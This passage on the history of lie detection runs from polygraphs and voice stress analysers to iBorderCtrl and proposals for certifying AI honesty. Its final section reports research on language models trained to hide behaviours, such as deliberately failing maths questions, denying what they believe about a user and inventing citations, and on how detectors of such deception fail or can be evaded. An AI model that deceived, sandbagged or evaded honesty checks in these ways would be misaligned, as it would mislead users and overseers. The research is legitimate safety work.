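None of these explanations accounts for Britain, which rejected the polygraph for intelligence officers and then imposed it on sex offenders. The British Psychological Society was almost as sceptical about validity in 2004 as it had been in 1986, but the people being tested had changed, and so had what the government wanted from them. An intelligence officer who wrongly failed could lose a career, and ministers would have to answer for it, whereas few voters will see an injustice if a released sex offender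 wrongly fails and may face stricter supervision. Grubin could also point to a danger that the public already feared. He told The Independent, in *Britain's hostility to lie detector tests 'misguided and irrational', says leading psychologist*, that British reluctance was putting children at risk.

Who controlled the research also mattered. The government asked Levey, who did not work for the intelligence agencies, about the test's validity, and his answer gave ministers a reason to stop. In Japan, the police science institute both trains examiners and studies the test, so it can get data from real cases, but it also has an interest in the results. For the British offender programme, Grubin led early trials, and his company later trained the examiners. The Kent researchers were independent of him, but the Ministry of Justice had asked them to count disclosures, which could not show how often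 the test was wrong.

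## Voice stress analysers and automated lie detection at borders

American police took up the polygraph decades before anyone thoroughly reviewed the evidence for it. By the time newer lie detectors came into wide use, the reviews of 1983 and 2003 had shown how to test such a device, so buyers could have asked for better evidence than Keeler ever gave. American police departments mostly bought the devices without such evidence. The British government paid for a long trial and then gave up on the software.

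### What the software measures and how companies sell it

A voice stress analyser is software that looks for signs of stress in a voice. The idea comes from research on "micro-tremors", tiny oscillations in contracting muscles. Makers assume that the stress of lying changes these tremors in the vocal cords, and that software can detect the change. The Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), probably the most widely used product among American police, draws each answer as a wave. A truthful answer is supposed to look like an upside-down V, and a deceptive one like an upside-down U with a flat top.

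Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007) point out in *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* that most makers of voice stress analysers don't claim to detect lies. Like polygraph examiners, they claim to detect stress that may come from lying. Researchers at an Air Force laboratory found that two such devices could recognise stress in a voice, but that nobody could easily tell the stress of lying from the stress of anger or fear.

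The makers of a rival product, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), claimed to have solved this problem. Amir Liberman developed LVA in Israel, and his company Nemesysco makes it there. The American distributor, V Worldwide, said the software applied 8,000 algorithms to 129 voice frequencies and could distinguish deception from excitement, confusion and other kinds of stress. The distributor also advertised a success rate of nearly 100 percent when experts used the software, but presented no studies to support the figure.

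A company named the National Institute for Truth Verification launched the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) in 1988, the year Congress banned most lie detector testing by private employers but left the police free to continue. By 2006 the company said that more than 1,400 American law enforcement agencies used the CVSA. Each had to pay at least $9,995 for the software and a laptop, and $1,440 for a six-day course. Students spent 16 of the course's 59 hours on reading charts and 15 on interviewing and interrogation. Those who passed an exam received a certificate, and they needed further training to keep it valid.

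Like a polygraph school's course, this shows that an officer has learned the method, not that it works. On its website, the company listed studies that supposedly validated the CVSA, although some had failed to show that it could detect deception. The company also announced there that the US government had classified the product as a "Restricted Crime Control Technology", which a police chief might easily mistake for an endorsement.

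Polygraph examiners campaigned against the new devices, and in states such as Kansas, Texas and Virginia they persuaded legislators to reserve mechanical lie detection for trained polygraph examiners. They had an interest in keeping competitors out, but the Defense Department also barred the military from using the CVSA because of the lack of evidence, while continuing to use the polygraph. For screening, this was partly a double standard. For specific incidents, however, experiments had found that the polygraph did better than chance, while most experiments with voice analysers had found that they did not.

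### The jail study in Oklahoma

The makers objected, as defenders of the polygraph had, that volunteers in experiments have too little to lose. Damphousse and colleagues therefore tested both products in a jail, with funding from the US Justice Department's research agency.

In February and March 2006, they interviewed 319 men whom police had recently brought to the Oklahoma County jail. They asked whether each man had used marijuana in the past 30 days, or cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or PCP in the past 72 hours. Each man then gave a urine sample, so the researchers could tell who had lied without relying on confessions. Both companies had trained the researchers and approved the questions. The rates below are averages across the five drugs:

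| | LVA | CVSA |
|---|---|---|
| Liars judged deceptive | 21% | 8% |
| Truthful people judged deceptive | 5% | 10% |

Taken together, the two products identified 15 percent of the liars. LVA's figure of 21 percent overstates how well it did, because it gives full weight to opiates and PCP, which very few men lied about. Across all the answers, the researchers caught 10 of 67 lies with LVA, while the distributor's experts caught 3 of 68 from the same recordings. If a certificate reflected real skill, the experts should have done better than people who had taken a one-week course.

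An agency could still have made the results sound good by quoting the overall percentage of correct judgements. With the CVSA, the researchers judged 83 percent of 844 answers correctly. But 763 of those answers were truthful, so they would have been right 90 percent of the time by believing every answer. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008), a summary for police readers, instead weighs the lies caught against the false alarms. On that measure, accuracy was about 50 percent, no better than chance.

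The men lied less than the researchers had expected. Of the 215 who tested positive for at least one drug, 14 percent denied all recent use. In a 2003 survey at the same jail without the software, the figure was 40 percent. Interviewers had told both groups that a urine test would follow, but told only the later group that a computer might detect their lies. Damphousse and colleagues call this strong support for a bogus pipeline effect.

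The comparison is weaker than an experiment because the groups were surveyed in different years, and the earlier survey was longer and took place in a hallway. The share who lied also fell unevenly, from 33 to 11 percent among marijuana users but only from 52 to 46 percent among cocaine users. The software may have encouraged men to admit the less serious offence while having little effect on whether they admitted the more serious one. Damphousse and colleagues found that when officers say the software works, they generally mean that they got a confession by telling a suspect the computer had caught him lying. The researchers also warn that impressionable suspects have confessed to crimes they did not commit because they believed the software.

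V Worldwide objected to the study after the researchers had collected the data. Its chief operating officer wrote that the questions came too quickly, that answering in full sentences was unnatural and that the men faced no real consequences for lying. The last objection is reasonable to some extent, since the interviews were confidential and nobody would face charges over an answer. But the company's trainers had insisted on full sentences, and one of them, after reading the study plan beforehand, had replied, "It should work!" The researchers agreed that someone should repeat the test on the company's terms, but noted that those terms made LVA almost untestable by their method. Police interviews are often tense and noisy, so a product that needs ideal conditions would be of limited use to police.

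### British benefit claims and the withdrawn article

In 2005 the British government promised to test voice analysis on people claiming benefits by telephone. The first trial began in May 2007 in the London borough of Harrow, using Nemesysco's technology under the name "voice risk analysis". An early review credited it with exposing 126 cheats and saving £110,000 in three months. A government spokesman told the NZ Herald that the department wanted to see the technology "rolled out across Britain as soon as possible". Nobody could tell from those figures how many cheats the council would have found by asking the same people the same questions by telephone without the software.

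*Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010) describes how the calls worked. The operator first asked for uncontroversial facts, such as the caller's name and address, so that the software could record her normal voice. He then read out a script about matters such as income and savings. If the software flagged an answer as risky, a message flashed on his screen and he heard a beep, but he could not depart from the script to ask more. At the end he put the caller on hold and decided what to do based on the alerts, her manner and his own experience. He might approve the claim, ask for documents or call her in for an interview.

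Capita, a contractor, licensed the software from its makers, trained the councils' staff and ran some of the calls itself. Staff told Adams and colleagues that the telephone and the script did the most to draw out information. They found the software's beeps unreliable, since background noise could set them off and some seemed random.

Most of the claimants interviewed had not noticed that the council was analysing their voices, although operators read out a message saying so. The software could hardly have deterred these people from lying, so its value depended on picking out the right callers. Adams and colleagues could not find enough honest claimants whom the software had flagged, or enough people who had given up their claims after a call, so their interviews provide little evidence about the people whom mistakes would have hurt most.

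While the trial was running, the best-known criticism of the technology disappeared from its publisher's website. Eriksson and Lacerda, two Swedish professors of phonetics, had published the article, *Charlantry in forensic speech science* (2007), in a journal of forensic speech science that December. They reviewed earlier tests, concluded that voice-based lie detectors perform at chance level, and examined the LVA patent. According to the passage Schneier (2009) quotes in *Lie Detector Charlatans*, any speech scientist who knew something about computers could see from the documents that the program's methods "have no scientific validity."

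Liberman and Nemesysco complained to the publisher that the article was defamatory and inaccurate, and that the professors had never asked for their side. On December 4, 2008, the publisher announced that it would stop offering the article online and would print a letter from the company. Nemesysco also warned the professors that it might sue them if they kept writing on the subject, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Lies, libel and layered voice analysis* (2009).

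The publisher was right that the journal should have invited a reply before printing such serious accusations against a named person. But removing the article didn't answer its argument, and Nemesysco could have done that by publishing a good test of its software. In an interview quoted in *Swedish researchers silenced by English law* (Crooks, 2010), Lacerda said he had expected a rebuttal, "but in the academic literature, not in court". He later supported a campaign to reform English libel law. Copies of the article spread online despite the threat and attracted more attention than the journal probably would have. Still, the threat might have led a less stubborn researcher to choose another subject.

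That same month, Prime Minister Gordon Brown presented plans to use the lie detectors against benefit fraud. The government dropped the plans in 2010, after trials that cost £2.16 million and an analysis covering 45,000 calls. According to The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*, only five of 23 pilots were judged successful. Among the nine councils that tried the software on new claims, three said it picked out risky callers without too many false alarms. Only one of the twelve that used it to review existing claims called its trial a success. With so many trials, a few might have looked successful by luck.

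In 2011 the Department for Work and Pensions said it "could not conclude that VRA worked effectively and consistently in a benefits environment" (*Freedom of Information request 3039/2011*, 2011). It had tested whether the software picked out the right claims, and stopped using it when the results were unsatisfactory. In the same years, the Ministry of Justice tested whether sex offenders disclosed more when they were polygraphed, and expanded its programme. Voice analysis had to meet a stricter standard in Britain mainly because officials wanted it to identify suspect claims rather than encourage disclosure.

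### What Illinois allows its police to do

Illinois requires licensed polygraph examiners to use instruments that record breathing and circulation, which voice analysers do not record. The state's licensing law makes an exception for police, according to FindLaw's *Registration or license required; exceptions*, which gives the law as of January 2025. Any fully trained, full-time certified police officer may use a voice analyser as an aid in a criminal investigation if a state board has approved the type of training.

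In Illinois, the suspect must agree in writing beforehand, and officers may not use the device secretly or during traffic stops. These protections are useful, especially because the CVSA course included four hours on covert interviewing. The law also forbids police departments to use voice analysers to screen job applicants or in internal investigations, even though detectives may use them on suspects.

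This may be sensible, because a detective can look for evidence to confirm or refute the result, while an applicant may lose the job. But the exception does not require the maker or the officer to show how often the device is right. Illinois has therefore required no more proof for the newer lie detector than for the polygraph, and users of the newer device may need less training.

### iBorderCtrl

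Like employers, border authorities have tried automated lie detectors because they have many people to check and little time for each. In 2011 the UK Border Agency ran a trial of software that looked for stress and deception in travellers' faces, partly by measuring heat. Another team tried an eye-tracking system called AVATAR on the southern US border. Little is known about the results of either trial.

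The European Union then gave €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a project that began in 2016 and aimed to speed up checks on non-EU citizens at land borders. Pilots were planned in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers would register before their journey, and the system would combine document checks, biometric matching and a risk score with an automated interview. The software would ask questions such as "What is in your case?" and score the traveller's face for what the developers called "biomarkers of deceit". A border guard would question anyone whose answers the software flagged as deceptive.

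*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) uses the developers' publications to reconstruct how the lie detector worked. The software cut the video of each answer into one-second segments and turned each segment into 38 numbers, for features such as blinking, head movements and redness of the face. One of the 38 recorded the person's gender. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, scored each segment as truthful or deceptive, and the software averaged the scores for each question.

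The developers trained and tested the network on 32 people playing roles. Twenty-two were men, and 22 were white Europeans. Those assigned to lie received false identities and packed a forbidden item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. The developers held back one liar and one truthful person, trained the network on the other 30 and tested it on that pair, repeating the process for nine pairs in all. On average, the network was right 73.67 percent of the time for liars and 75.56 percent for truthful people.

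Accuracy varied widely among the nine liars. The network was right every time for five of them, but only 10 percent of the time for another. When the developers let the same people appear in both the training and test data, accuracy rose to about 95 percent. A border system can't rely on that figure, because its network won't have been trained on the travellers it assesses. The increase suggests that the network had learned much more about 30 particular faces than about lying.

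The developers had 86,586 video segments, but thousands of segments of one man's face mostly give information about that man. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik conclude that the network probably "overfits", meaning that it has learned accidental features of its examples that won't help with new people, though they could not prove this without the data. They also question whether cameras recording 30 frames a second could capture expressions that may last only a twenty-fifth of a second. Researchers who study such expressions typically record 200 frames a second.

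Even a larger sample of actors could not show that lying looks different from fear on the faces of real travellers, because someone pretending to smuggle soap powder risks nothing and an honest traveller whose family is waiting across the border may be terrified.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik then accept the claimed accuracy for the sake of argument and apply it to a border. If 50 of 1,000 travellers lie, the software flags about 37 of them, along with about 232 honest people, so about one in seven of those flagged is lying. If one traveller in 1,000 lies, the figure falls to about one in 330. A guard who knew this could largely ignore the flags, but then the software would hardly speed up his work. If he trusted them, hundreds of honest people in every thousand travellers would face extra questioning.

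Testing unproven ideas is a normal use of public research money, so the grant alone does not show that EU officials believed in the lie detector. It does give the public a reason to want to see the results and the ethical reviews. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued when the EU agency managing the grant refused to release many of the project's documents. In *Breyer v REA* (2021), the EU's General Court found fault with part of the refusal but let the agency withhold much of the material to protect the developers' commercial interests. The Court of Justice rejected his appeal in 2023. Companies may need such protection for their program code, but it is harder to justify for evidence about how often a publicly funded lie detector is wrong.

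### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers systems that police, migration and border authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools". It classes them as high-risk, which means authorities may use them under certain conditions if other laws allow it. A polygraph whose charts an examiner scores by hand falls outside the Act because it uses no artificial intelligence.

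The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The training and test data must be representative enough, given the system's purpose, of the people it will judge. Before using the system, a public authority must assess how it may affect fundamental rights. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027.

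On paper, the Act demands more than Illinois does of a polygraph examiner or a voice analyser. A developer who offered results from 32 role-players would struggle to argue that they represented travellers at the Hungarian border. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy for lie detectors and sets no minimum. It also doesn't require independent scientists to confirm that faces or voices reveal lies. Developers generally assess their own lie detectors, and police and border authorities register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

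So a company could comply by carefully documenting a weak test, unless a regulator decided that the data or accuracy was inadequate. The company could then put the EU's CE mark on its lie detector. A police force might take the mark as proof that the device detects lies, just as visitors to the CVSA website could take "Restricted Crime Control Technology" as a recommendation.

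## Testing and certifying the honesty of AI systems

The lie detectors in the earlier cases are all used on people. Researchers are now building tests to detect when AI systems lie, and California has passed two laws about the outside auditors who might one day use them. These tests work fairly well when researchers instruct a system to lie. Most work much worse on systems trained to hide something, and nobody has shown that they can catch a system that deceives without being instructed or trained to. An honesty certificate issued today would therefore rest on weak evidence. We know this mainly because the people who build the tests have published their failures, which polygraph examiners seldom did.

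### Honesty and accuracy

The AI systems discussed here are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. A model is honest when its statements match what it internally represents as true. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The answer is an honest mistake if the model represents Sydney as the capital, but a lie if it represents Canberra as the capital. An answer can also be accurate but dishonest, as when a model that represents Sydney as the capital answers "Canberra" to mislead the user.

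Anyone with an atlas can check whether these answers are accurate. To check whether they are honest, an auditor has to find out what the model represents as true, which researchers usually call its "belief". In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind say that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it has one helps people predict what it will do. A model can have beliefs in this sense without being conscious. But different beliefs can predict the same behaviour, so there may be doubt about which one the model has.

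### The proposal of 2021

The idea of certifying AI honesty goes back at least to *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. They feared that one AI system might tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people, and that the usual restraints on lying would not work well. Many laws against lying require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for a program, and concern for reputation may not restrain a program.

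The 2021 paper "Truthful AI" proposed two kinds of institution. A certifier would evaluate a system before its release. An adjudicator would judge particular statements after release, when somebody challenged them. The paper suggested that a combination might be best because each would miss things that the other could catch. Certification could be voluntary, with customers looking for the certificate, or compulsory throughout an app store, an industry or a country.

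They suggested, among other things, an "honesty certification" procedure that would approve only the kinds of system whose honesty evaluators could check. But they thought it was a mistake to rely on honesty alone. A developer who wanted a system to lie could build one that nobody could interpret. A large system might also have many parts, like a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be false. Worst of all, a developer could get a system through an honesty test by training it to believe something false. For example, a sales model that represented a useless pill as effective could recommend it honestly.

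Evans and colleagues therefore preferred a standard based on truth. Developers would have to prevent "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as such. Evaluators could check a system's statements against the facts without having to determine what it believes. But some institution would have to decide what is true, and political interests might capture it and use it for censorship.

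Checking accuracy also fails when a system understands a subject better than its evaluators do. If evaluators accept claims they can't verify, the system can lie freely, but if they reject those claims, users lose the benefit of what it knows. A test of honesty would be most valuable in these cases. Evans and colleagues hoped that more transparent AI systems might one day allow "some analogue of a lie detector test".

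### How detectors of AI lies work

A detector of AI lies judges whether a system's statement contradicts what the system represents as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares four such detectors. All three researchers work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

One of the four uses the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. A second AI model reads both the reasoning and the answer, without seeing any instructions to lie, and rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the first model lied. Cooney and colleagues counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie. If the reasoning states that the user is female and that the model should deny knowing this, the second model can easily detect the lie. The method is much less useful if a model writes no reasoning, or if the reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

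Another detector uses the probabilities that a language model calculates for each word it might produce next. After a suspected lie, the detector sends the model 50 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie and records how much more probable "yes" was than "no" for each. A statistical program has learned from examples of lying and honest conversations which patterns in these 50 numbers tend to follow a lie. The program can learn these patterns without anyone understanding why lying should affect the answers. But without an explanation, it is hard to predict whether the patterns will appear in other models or after other kinds of lie, which was also a problem for polygraph research.

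The other two detectors are "probes", which use activations, the long lists of numbers a model calculates as it produces text. Researchers collect activations from examples of lying and of honesty, then train a simple classifier to tell them apart. The Apollo probe scores the activations behind each word of an answer and averages the scores. Cooney and colleagues developed the other probe themselves. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message and apply the probe to the activations as it answers yes or no. Because the training examples include models that lied and then denied it, the probe can flag a lie even when the model answers "no".

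Like a polygraph examiner, a researcher has to choose a cut-off. Cooney and colleagues set it so that the probes and the probability detector would each flag about 1 percent of a set of ordinary answers. Small decisions about the cut-off can change the results a great deal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Apollo probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the earlier team's code set the cut-off differently from the published description. With the cut-off corrected, the probe caught 73.2 percent. They could find the discrepancy because the earlier team had released its code, whereas nobody outside the CIA could check the classified research that the agency cited in 1983.

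### Lies told on instruction and lies learned in training

Cooney and colleagues first tested the four detectors on lies that 31 models told on instruction. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly, then repeated them with one of 64 instructions encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lying. Half of the lying instructions also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. They used about 5,000 answers per model. All four detectors did clearly better than chance overall, and they tended to do better on more capable models.

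The harder test used models that had been trained to hide something. Cooney and colleagues made 13 of these from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some invented academic citations when asked about AI safety. Others deliberately got maths questions wrong, but only in English, or assumed that every user was a woman while denying that they knew the user's sex. For each, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour, collected the original model's answers under those instructions, and then trained the model on edited versions of the answers with the instructions removed.

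The team also had to show that the models held the beliefs they denied. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. The team kept only answers in which the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, then checked whether the belief affected tasks that the training had not covered. For example, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model trained to believe that the user was female chose the feminine form of the verb. The models based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the user's supposed sex in 60 percent of such tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78 percent. On 94 percent of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

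Results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A detector can't get a good score by calling everything honest. These are the medians:

| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Models trained to hide something |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
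| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An appendix to the paper gives somewhat different figures for the two original Qwen models, between 0.76 and 0.95, but the drop is large with either set.

The detector that reads written reasoning did best on the trained models, scoring 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this score is partly a result of how they selected the examples, because they kept only answers in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. By inference, this is the same problem that made polygraph records based on confessions misleading, since in both cases the way of establishing the truth favoured the test. The same detector scored only 0.53 on lies that Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that does not write out its reasoning before answering, was instructed to tell.

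The other detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave an original Qwen model the instructions about the user's sex without training it on them, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored close to chance, so they apparently could not detect this kind of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so its later drop probably came from the training. A customer who had seen only the trivia results would have had no warning of either failure.

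The Apollo probe did worse partly because the cut-off chosen on ordinary conversations no longer separated lies from honest answers. The National Research Council's accuracy index for the polygraph does not depend on a cut-off, and on that measure the probe fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75, because it still tended to give lies higher suspicion scores than honest answers. A better cut-off might recover some of the lost accuracy, but to find it a certifier would need labelled examples of the lies in question, and a model that is hiding something will not supply them.

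The results might have been different with other models. Both were Qwen models, and their training may have made them resemble models that follow instructions to lie. Nobody trained them to evade the detectors, which could have made the scores even worse. Cooney and colleagues think detectors may already be useful as one clue among many in an audit, which they call the "weak hope". The "strong hope" is that a detector could support a claim such as "there is at least a 95 percent chance that this model does not believe it has this goal". They consider this far out of reach for current methods. Certifying that a model is honest would require something much closer to the strong hope.

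Asking a model whether it has something to hide doesn't solve the problem. When asked 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims and training, Llama 3.3 70B gave four false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective, although nobody had trained it to have one. On questions about four particular hidden behaviours, it falsely confessed between 17.5 and 20 percent of the time, while the two original Qwen models did so at most 2.5 percent of the time. Innocent people also confess falsely, though presumably for different reasons. An auditor who counted every confession as a success would make Llama look dishonest and easy to catch.

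### Missing examples of strategic deception

AI safety researchers worry most about lies that are part of a plan. For example, a model might deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities so that its developer will release it. Smith and colleagues call this strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To find out whether a detector catches it, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty, but Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have such examples.

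Some apparent deception is probably a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to relieve itself, then go out and play. It has misled its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what the owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be producing a learned response without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A detector that recognised such reflexes might miss planned deception, and vice versa.

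In other examples the model may be playing a part. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty test that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been an incident there, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, and then assured the President that all was well. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but an author who writes dialogue for a liar is not lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such instructions, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have made the scene seem artificial, so these guesses don't prove that Gemini treated it as fiction when it answered the President.

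Instructions can also change what a model represents as true. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, and then had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying, and a lie detector would have been correct not to flag its answers.

Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems and found none sufficient. Researchers can label an example as deceptive when the model's reasoning openly describes the deception, but they can't tell whether a detector would also catch deception that the model doesn't write about. They can train models to have hidden beliefs, but they still have to check that the training worked. They can look for deception in everyday use, but a model's behavior there has even more possible explanations. Or they can hope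 that a detector developed on simple lies will also work on complicated ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it may, but think nobody can currently test this.

Cooney and colleagues partly answered this seven months later with 13 models, because most of the hidden beliefs they tested on new tasks also affected the models' behaviour there. But they point out that proving a model believes something it denies is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they can already detect somehow. They could not include a lie that left no trace in a model's reasoning or other behaviour. Studies of real polygraph tests had a similar gap, because they left out the cases in which nobody ever learned the truth.

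Even a detector that passed such tests could stop working if developers used it in training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that a model trained this way may learn to evade the detector rather than to be honest.

### Who could issue a certificate

A developer can test its own models and publish the results. According to Smith and colleagues, xAI's 2025 risk management framework uses MASK. Publishing a score is better than just claiming that a model is honest, and outsiders can run the same test. But the developer chooses the test, and if models treat some of its scenarios as fiction, the score partly measures how they write fiction.

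Outside auditors would have less reason to choose a flattering test, although they too may depend on developers for business. On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws that concern such auditors. One of them, *AB 1405*, covers the registration of AI auditors (CalMatters, 2026). An early version would have required auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and set minimum standards for AI audits carried out under state law (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). A public register helps customers see who is auditing whom. But like the Illinois polygraph licence, it does not show that auditors' verdicts are correct unless the state checks them.

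The other law, SB 813, changed substantially in the legislature. According to the law firm Pillsbury, under the 2025 version the state's attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have given developers a defence in some civil lawsuits. That defence would have made a certificate valuable to a developer even if the test behind it didn't work. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a later version, in which a state commission would have written standards for assessing AI systems and procedures for suspending auditors.

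The final law sets up a voluntary scheme under the Government Operations Agency, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author. The state will establish "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models, with requirements meant to ensure, among other things, that they have appropriate expertise. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes the aim as checking whether safety measures and other safeguards work as intended.

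That aim could include checking a developer's claim that its model is honest. Requiring expertise is sensible but not enough, because experts can be skilled users of a test that doesn't work, like the distributor's experts in the Oklahoma jail study. California would also need to ask how often an organisation's honesty test misses known lies and flags honest answers on models similar to the one it is assessing. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there is no record yet of how strict the state will be. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) is only about 1,700 words long, and the agency will presumably have to settle many details.

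### A narrow statement and a broad label

Suppose that a company sells a maths tutor based on Qwen 3.6 27B, and parents worry that it gives wrong answers on purpose to keep their children subscribed. The company hires an auditor. She asks the tutor whether it ever does this, the tutor denies it, and the "did you lie?" probe doesn't flag the denial. She could report the result in either of these ways:

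| Narrow statement | Broad label |
|---|---|
| "The probe did not flag the tutor's denial that it gives wrong answers on purpose. In a 2026 study of 13 models trained to hide various behaviours, this kind of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The study did not cover models that had learned to lie in other ways." | "Certified honest" |

Cooney and colleagues' results support the narrow statement. The label leaves out the question, the test and its error rate. A parent who saw it would probably conclude that the tutor never lies about anything, and might also assume that its maths is right.

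A balanced accuracy of 0.65 could mean, for example, that the probe catches 40 percent of lies and passes 90 percent of honest answers. If the auditor initially thought the tutor's denial was equally likely to be honest or a lie, a pass from the probe should raise her estimate that it was honest only from 50 to 60 percent. Asking 20 more questions would help less than she might expect, because if the probe misses one of a model's lies, it will probably miss similar ones too.

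The narrow statement would be hard to fit on packaging and would do little to help the company sell subscriptions. This is a reason to expect companies to push for the label, much as the makers of voice analysers preferred to advertise a single impressive percentage.

### How far the polygraph's history applies

Testing a model differs from testing a person in several ways that matter for certification. Comparisons here without a cited source are inferences.

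An auditor can ask a model the same question thousands of times, and the model can start each time with no memory of the earlier attempts, whereas a person who retakes a polygraph test remembers the first one. This repetition should let researchers measure the errors of a lie detector for models much more precisely than anyone has measured the polygraph's.

Tests of an AI system's honesty don't necessarily measure the right thing. Evans and colleagues note that if a system states a negligent falsehood once in every 1,000 inputs, evaluators need thousands of inputs to estimate the rate, and those inputs have to resemble real conversations. A model might also recognise that it is being tested. Cooney and colleagues raise the possibility that a capable model could make its lies easy to detect during an evaluation and save subtler ones for later, but they knew of no study that had examined this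 directly for detectors of AI lies.

Researchers can also look inside a model with a probe, which reads some of the calculations that produce an answer. This is an advantage over the polygraph, which records sweat and breathing, several steps removed from a lie. But a probe will work on new kinds of lie only if they leave traces similar to those of known lies. Smith and colleagues compare this with questioning a suspect, which they say can succeed because lying tends to make people tense and an interrogator can exploit that. Someone can also lie calmly, however. A model might likewise have some internal feature that is active whenever it lies, or it might produce each kind of lie in a different way. Nobody yet knows which is true. Outside auditors also need the developer's permission to look inside a private model.

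The biggest advantage may be that researchers can build models that lie. Security agencies could not produce 13 real spies with known secrets to test a polygraph on, so they had to use volunteers who had committed staged offences. Cooney and colleagues could build the models they needed and release them, so that others can test rival detectors on the same lies. But a model trained to hide its maths ability may be no more like a dangerous deceiver than a student acting out a theft is like a murder suspect.

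Made-up cases can also be mislabeled. Cooney and colleagues used another AI model to check a set of examples in which a model under pressure had supposedly lied about hazardous science. The checker's answer differed from the official one in 34 percent of the examples marked as lies. The checker may have been wrong in some of these cases, but the researchers' spot checks suggested that many of the underlying questions were faulty, so a detector could be scored as wrong when it was right.

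Models also change much faster than people. A developer can retrain a model overnight and keep the old name, or give it new instructions that alter what it represents as true, as the researchers did when they told Gemini that it was Qwen. Evans and colleagues asked how a user could know that she is talking to the system that the certifier examined, a question that doesn't arise when an employer has a worker take a polygraph test. They suggested running the system on a trusted third party's computers, or auditing developers from time to time and withdrawing the certificates of any who had swapped the system.

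The consequences of mistakes differ too. A false positive doesn't take away a model's livelihood, although its developer may lose money and its users may lose a good product. A false negative on a model could do far more harm than one on an employee, because the same model may talk to millions of people. But as Evans and colleagues point out, developers could record everything an AI system says, so that an adjudicator can examine it later. Few people would accept such surveillance of human beings.
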